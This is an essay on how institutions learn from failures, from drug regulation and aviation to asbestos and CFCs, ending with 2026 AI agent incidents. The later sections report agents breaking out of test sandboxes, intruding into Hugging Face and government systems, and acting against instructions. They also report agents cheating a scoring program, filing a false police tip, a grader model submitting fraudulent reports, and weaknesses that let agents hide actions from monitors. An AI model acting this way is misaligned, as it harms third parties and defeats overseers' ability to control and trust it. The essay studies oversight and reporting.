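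Congress changed the law again in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices, and the thalidomide scandal won him votes for a bill that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this requirement would not have stopped it. Other parts of the law, such as a duty to report side effects, were more relevant.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs a year after 1962 as before, and he blamed the new law for most of the fall. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. A rule that follows a disaster can also cause harm, which is hard to observe because nobody records which patients died for lack of a drug that was never developed.

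The same system missed a slower danger, described in one of 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. They kept prescribing it after a controlled trial in 1953 found that it didn't work. In 1971, doctors in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age and found that seven of their mothers had taken DES. The doctors probably wouldn't have noticed the link if the drug had caused a common cancer.

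### Near misses in aviation

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and nearly flew into a hill in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and crashed into the hill.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their own errors. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites this system as an example of how confidentiality encourages people to report.

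According to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, about one in 350,000 passengers who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 died on it. Between 2018 and 2022 the figure was about one in 13.7 million, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, navigation and weather radar explain some of the improvement, and nobody can say how much came from reports and investigations.

Even the second period includes two crashes with the same cause. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after faulty sensor data led its software to push the nose down repeatedly, killing 189 people. Investigators quickly learned what was wrong, but the FAA treated reminding pilots how to respond as enough while Boeing prepared a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysts estimated that the unrepaired fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Less than five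 months later another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

### Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same error at full power could expose the core, but the warning never reached other plants. In March 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, made the same error, and about half the core melted.

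As with the TWA crash, some people already knew about the problem but had not told those who needed to know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules, and plant owners set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and circulate reports of mishaps. The owners had a strong incentive, since another accident at any plant might have closed them all. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, after the regulator had let the owner postpone an inspection.

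The accident also made it possible to check a forecast. A 1975 study, cited in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put the chance of such an accident at between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250 for each year a reactor runs. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years by 1979, so the study implied between 0.016 and 1.6 accidents. One accident fits the pessimistic end of that range much better than the optimistic end.

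Some critics say Americans overreacted when they stopped building nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner point out that utilities had already deferred or cancelled about two-thirds of their 191 projects by late 1975, largely because borrowing had become expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected.

### Harms that took decades to appear

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that a year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated a man of 33 who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. In 1906 Murray told a government inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

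A government study finally examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those employed for 20 years or more, the share was 66%. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but officials brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk.

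Asbestos also causes lung cancer, typically 20 to 25 years after exposure begins, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40 years. Factories had usually reduced their dust by the time researchers could count the deaths, so managers could blame the deaths on earlier conditions. Nobody could show whether the new conditions were safe until another 20 years had passed. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

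A long delay also means a ban comes too late for many people. Suppose that 1,000 workers a year start breathing a dust that kills 5% of them 40 years later. By the time the first of them die, 40,000 people have breathed it, and about 2,000 will die even if the government bans it that day. If the dust killed after one month, only about 80 people would have breathed it, and about four would die. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous* (Slavin, 2006) gives an estimate of 90,000 British deaths from mesothelioma between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001.

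Tobacco companies prolonged the delay. Bommasani and colleagues recount that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The companies confirmed the danger in their own research while telling the public that it was uncertain, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous". South Dakota had considered a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

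Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar case among oil companies. Between 63% and 83% of the global warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries, the people who had the evidence would lose money if anyone acted on it.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any damage.

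In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Scientists had predicted a slow thinning around the world but not a hole, which depends on reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. Monitoring set up to detect one kind of harm may discard evidence of another.

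Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, but it also required regular scientific reviews. After these reviews, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely, by 1996 in rich countries. The environmental health network CHE (2013) repeats a UN estimate that action since 1987 has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, independent scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

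Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should also consider harm that has not yet happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. CFCs are a better example for most purposes, because the science was good but incomplete. The theory justified a cheap first step before observation justified a more expensive one. It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and had prospective substitutes.

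### Early rules for gene splicing and road locomotives

In 1974 biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and allowed others only in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria.

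The NIH then looked for evidence on whether its guidelines were too strict. In one experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments from the guidelines.

The early rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory, because few places met the required standard. Since no known accident occurred, nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented one. The rules were easy to relax because they were conditions on grants, which an agency could rewrite as results came in. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. A statute would probably have taken longer to change.

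Britain's red flag law is the usual example of the opposite. The Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, carrying a red flag and helping horses to pass. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker until 1896, by which time light motor cars had arrived. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from an American free-market think tank, argues without giving figures that the law also stopped people from learning how to behave around fast vehicles, so more were hurt after its repeal.

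When Parliament required a man with a flag to walk ahead of road locomotives in 1865, it was responding to heavy steam engines that were already damaging roads and frightening horses. Its mistake was to keep the rule when motor cars arrived. People did have reason to fear motor vehicles. In 1930, with fewer than 2.5 million vehicles on the road, more than 7,000 people died in British traffic. Today, with over 40 million vehicles, the figure is about 1,600. Driving tests, better roads and safer cars all helped reduce deaths, and the flag rule would have been a poor substitute for any of them.

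### How often early warnings are false

The European Environment Agency's case studies are the best-known attempt to learn from such histories. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the first volume's editors asked when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what the lessons were. In most cases, years or decades separated the warning from effective action.

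The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* doesn't show that early warnings are usually right, because its editors selected hazards that turned out to be real. Dickinson's history of technology panics has the opposite bias. The *Late lessons* editors asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones, so the second volume (2013) included a review of such cases by Hansen and Tickner.

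Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

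Four out of 88 cases is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They don't count the uncertain third of cases as false alarms. If all of those proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to about 33, or 38%. Their definition also excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no government restricted it, even though many British parents stopped using it.

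The four genuine false alarms also have little to do with banning new technologies. In one, American officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return. In another, the government required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In a third, the FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

The fourth was a vaccination campaign. In January 1976 twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, the expected epidemic never came, and some people died because of the campaign.

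That outcome doesn't by itself show that the decision was wrong. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, even without counting the lives the vaccine might have saved, though this also leaves out side effects. Experts had reason to think the chance was higher, because every new strain they knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. The more serious criticism is that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a clearer sign of a pandemic before using it. One adviser suggested this, but the head of the Center for Disease Control and some of his colleagues thought distribution would take too long.

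Officials can sometimes reduce a risk without a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, could also form chemicals that cause cancer. The American government made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals.

### What governments do after a crisis

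*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, examines how governments change their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Its cases come from the United States, Europe and Japan, and other chapters apply economics, psychology and political science. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. Wiener (2014), one of the editors, stressed that crises only sometimes lead to new rules. A crisis may also not have caused the rule that followed it, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, describe their examples as "arguably" driven by crises.

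A strong response to a single accident can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a plant has a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100, and a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the plant is the more dangerous kind rises to about 92%. But people also judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, so a vivid accident may frighten them more than the evidence warrants, while thousands of scattered deaths from air pollution get little attention.

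The same accident can lead to very different rules. Balleisen (2014) lists studies of how the United States, Germany, France and Japan responded to nuclear accidents. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept nearly all of its own. American regulators required plants to keep extra pumps and generators. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Economists have estimated that the coal Germany burned in place of nuclear power caused hundreds of additional deaths a year. The American and Japanese changes addressed what had gone wrong at Fukushima much more directly than Germany's closures did.

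Politicians under pressure often adopt whatever proposal is ready. This worked well in 1938 because the drug bill already addressed the right problem. When nobody has prepared a good proposal, a government can satisfy the demand for action by renaming an agency or publishing a plan. People who expect a failure can therefore improve the response by working out the remedy beforehand, even if they can't predict when it will happen.

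### Conditions for learning

In the successful cases, the failure usually came soon after its cause and did visible damage. Investigators could trace it to a particular product or mistake, and the damage was limited enough that people could recover. Elixir sulfanilamide met all of these conditions, while asbestos met almost none.

Who investigated also mattered. When the asbestos company Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study its workers, he found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among those with 20 years' exposure. The directors tried to stop him from publishing the result. In the United States, Irving Selikoff could not get an asbestos manufacturer's records, so he used a trade union's instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure. Until the 1960s, almost all the research on leaded petrol came from the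 industry or scientists it paid, according to the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Independent researchers then showed that the lead levels the industry called normal were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

These conditions make learning possible but don't guarantee it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how a student, Robert Morris, released a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) in 1988. It reached 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day. The failure was quick, obvious and limited, and everyone knew who had caused it. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. Researchers had warned about computer security more than a decade before the worm, and by the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was too widespread to replace.

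Even a known remedy does not always lead to quick action. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after opposition from the car industry. As late as 1984, a poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues quote an official estimate that seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year. They warn against applying the example too directly to AI, because drivers can choose to wear a belt without a law, but individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

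## What changed after AI failures

The AI failures of 2026 came to light much faster than the harm from asbestos or tobacco. In the best-known cases, AI agents entered other organisations' computers during tests or training, and somebody traced the intrusions within weeks or months. None is known to have injured anyone. These cases are therefore a fairly favourable test of whether companies and governments learn from failure.

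The companies had also had warnings. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for a report on February and March 2026 and updated since, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone to some degree.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this arrangement failed.

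The trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service they all used. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the next problem didn't know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

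Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day the agents gained control of one of its research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

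Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, had noticed it. OpenAI's alarm came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Warning signs also went unheeded before the accident at Three Mile Island.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis in August. In one week, 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left OpenAI's own report to cover the missed warnings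 in May and most of the later attack on the company's network. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, complained that the outside investigators had limited access to OpenAI's systems.

The investigations found specific causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. Most of them already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which it did not. Some agents took no part in the break-in and wrote that it was unethical.

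OpenAI also examined what might have prevented the attack. Models in these tests could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and controls of the public version of ChatGPT. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from this incident. An attack that the developers had not studied would be a fairer test.

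### Two pauses and the promised rules

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. For the most serious alerts, staff should then stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. At a rate of 70,000 messages a week, agents could exchange about 200 more in half an hour. OpenAI later built a system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order, according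 to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, though someone must first decide to give that order.

The attack was only one reason for the August pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities require which safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger protection. OpenAI therefore had both an if-then commitment and an observed failure as reasons to pause, and outsiders can't tell which had more influence.

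On 20 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, a model the company was training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after revealing that it was investigating what its agents had done on American government websites over the summer. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports that agents had, for example, published already public data from the financial regulator without being asked.

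OpenAI ended its September pause in training on 1 October, after 11 days, but said so only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data-compression program that many websites use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but nobody had recognised it as a security problem and they had not released a new version. OpenAI's tests therefore also helped other users of Brotli.

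OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back. The decision was expensive, and OpenAI made it before any customer could use the model.

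The promised rules have arrived only in part. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI would rewrite its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for a written, evidence-based argument that a training run is safe to continue. In October the company revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that current models don't yet fully follow it. According to the November document, frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a model must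 pass a safety review before each new stage. The rewritten Preparedness Framework itself had apparently not appeared by early December. OpenAI adopted all of these rules voluntarily and could withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Outsiders can now check some of this work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request this simply because a finding is unfavourable.

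An earlier review shows why such access is useful. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### Failures that took months to surface

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes this to an outside company's test environment that had internet access by mistake. A similar mistake in May let a Google model enter the systems of three companies. Google and Meta each took months to disclose breaches that happened during tests.

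Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October, it disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). The murder tip dates from July, so it doesn't show that the August changes failed.

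Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but the company said this had nothing to do with any incident. If that is true, the delay isn't an example of learning from failure, even though it may make the models safer.

The people affected by the Australian incident waited longest to be told. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and obtained non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic investigation into whether agents had entered other government systems. A strict reporting deadline might not have helped much, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. California's and New York's reporting laws, for example, do not specify how hard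 a company must look for incidents.

OpenAI had not been looking hard enough for safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more on 16 September and introduced a new way for staff to report them. A month later its public list had grown to 19. Most of them happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). On 26 June, for example, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it was not authorised to use, and OpenAI found out in September. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

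Reuters revealed an incident involving a wiki that OpenAI had known about but had not disclosed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company thought it was similar to examples it had already published. OpenAI also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it has since published its own framework. Its explanation is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of voluntary reporting, since the company with the most to lose decides which incidents to report.

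New failures have occurred since the summer. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. On 20 October the research group Epoch AI noticed about 40 agents probing its website during another organisation's experiment, which reportedly used a Google model (AndreyEx, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*).

It is hard to tell from these disclosures whether failures are becoming more common. Suppose a company's agents cause 50 incidents a month, and the company notices 10% of them and records 5. If better controls cut the number to 20 and better monitoring catches half of those, it records 10. The recorded number has doubled although the true number has fallen by 60%. To measure progress, outsiders would need incident rates from random samples, dated by when each incident happened rather than when it was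 discovered.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

Reporting rules for driverless cars are older and stricter. Since June 2021 America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. At first companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes.

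The 2023 Cruise crash, in which a robotaxi dragged an injured woman, tested this system. Cruise reported the collision promptly but left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. Twenty-two days after the crash, California suspended the company's permit to run cars without drivers. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

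Cruise left something out of its report despite the reporting duty, but the duty gave the government grounds to punish the company for the omission. The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permit did much more damage. A company that omits an AI agent's intrusion from a voluntary list may have broken no law.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has recalled its software several times. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move. Human drivers might also have misjudged it, but independently of one another. Every Waymo car ran the same software, so they all shared the fault, and the company could correct it across the fleet with one update. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars for a fault that could make them hit gates and chains, though it had already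 fixed the fault the previous November.

Another fault, which was harder to fix, involved school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 cars. Nobody was hurt in these cases. Because the district had cameras on its buses, outsiders could check whether the repair worked.

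The federal crash reports don't include how many miles each company's cars have driven, so ten crashes might mean that a fleet is dangerous or just that it is large. A regulator can still see the crashes, order an investigation and require a repair. The United States had no comparable federal system for AI agents in 2026.

### Responses by governments

The European Union amended its AI Act, but mostly to postpone parts of it. The amendment, known as the Omnibus, followed an earlier redesign of the Act for general-purpose models and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into products such as machinery until 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It therefore revised these rules before anyone could see whether they worked.

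The Omnibus also contained a binding response to an observed failure. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some of them of children. European legislators then added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Omnibus. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the incident, which is quick for European law. As with the American drug law of 1938, legislators could act quickly because they already had a suitable bill in progress.

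An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so it may learn things they have not published. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

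The day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it has had some effect. OpenAI cited it seven weeks later when announcing its four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

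California took the more forceful step of suing OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet examined these allegations. The case could set a precedent, or it could end in a settlement, as several of the suits over chatbots and suicide did.

The companies have themselves asked for more rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards under which a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of ability. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't know whether its rivals had comparable standards. It did not explain who would enforce the limits. It prefers to measure ability by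 how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### How much the failures taught

| Failure | Who brought it to light | Delay before disclosure | What changed | Was the change binding? | Similar failures since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days; 8 for OpenAI's role | Two-week training pause, more monitoring | No | Yes, a smaller one on 20 September |
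| OpenAI model online during training, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | 5 days | 11-day pause, no live internet in frontier training | No | A different kind on 6 October |
| Anthropic's test breaches, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months | Some tests and training paused | No | More cases disclosed, at least one from before the change |
| Google's test breaches, May 2026 | Google | Months | Unclear | No | Reportedly, in an outside experiment in October |
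| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | 84 days | Government investigation | No new rule | Unclear |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Cruise, which left out the dragging | 1 day for the collision, longer for the dragging | Permit suspended, recall, fines | Yes | Cruise's robotaxi service closed |
| Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 | A video and a school district | Days or weeks | Recall of about 3,000 cars | Yes | Yes, after the first software update |
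| Sexualised images from Grok, winter 2025–26 | Users and journalists | Days | EU ban from December 2026 | Yes | Too early to judge |

These incidents give some support to the case for learning from failure. The intrusions did limited damage, investigators explained much of what had happened, and OpenAI made real sacrifices to prevent a repetition. It noticed the September incident itself and stopped it while it was small, whereas in July its agents had been active for weeks. OpenAI's disclosure also seems to have encouraged Anthropic, which published its own breaches nine days later.

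The same cases can also be read less favourably. OpenAI missed signs for almost two months, and other organisations did not learn for months that its agents had been in their systems. Nearly all the changes AI companies made were voluntary. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the September incident and told the public three weeks after that. A few months without an incident could lead to what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where confidence grows but is still too low to justify the next step.

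The optimistic reading is better supported for engineering than for government. Companies can find and repair a flaw within days, and they have a commercial reason to do so when customers might leave. They have much less reason to search for failures nobody else has noticed, or to stay paused while rivals continue. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that commercial pressure usually defeats voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample so far, but it is a single decision, made under intense public scrutiny.

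Governments also need to know in advance who would respond to a larger incident. Mengesha and colleagues compared 13 government powers, such as shutting down a model, with a range of hypothetical crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so a gap in any one of those 12 could undermine the response. In this small pilot, the researchers supplied the ratings themselves, and they treat the numbers as illustrative. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a register in which companies and agencies would file their plans for such events beforehand. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out during the incident that they were dealing with the same attack. A register might have told each of them whom to call, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice its agents sooner.

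Fixing one AI system after a failure doesn't prevent the same failure in others. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported failures by AI agents in a safe environment, including deleted databases and payments in the wrong units. They reproduced the original damage in 96 of them (89%), though some of those required older or weaker models or changes to the set-up. According to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, the five leading models they tested repeated the failures in up to about 30% of cases. Reminding the agent of the rules in its instructions didn't prevent most of the damage. In the 72 cases that did real damage, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target and having permission to take serious actions without a check or limit. People who deploy agents can correct both without waiting for a better model.

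A fix can also cause a new problem. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, but said it was uncertain.

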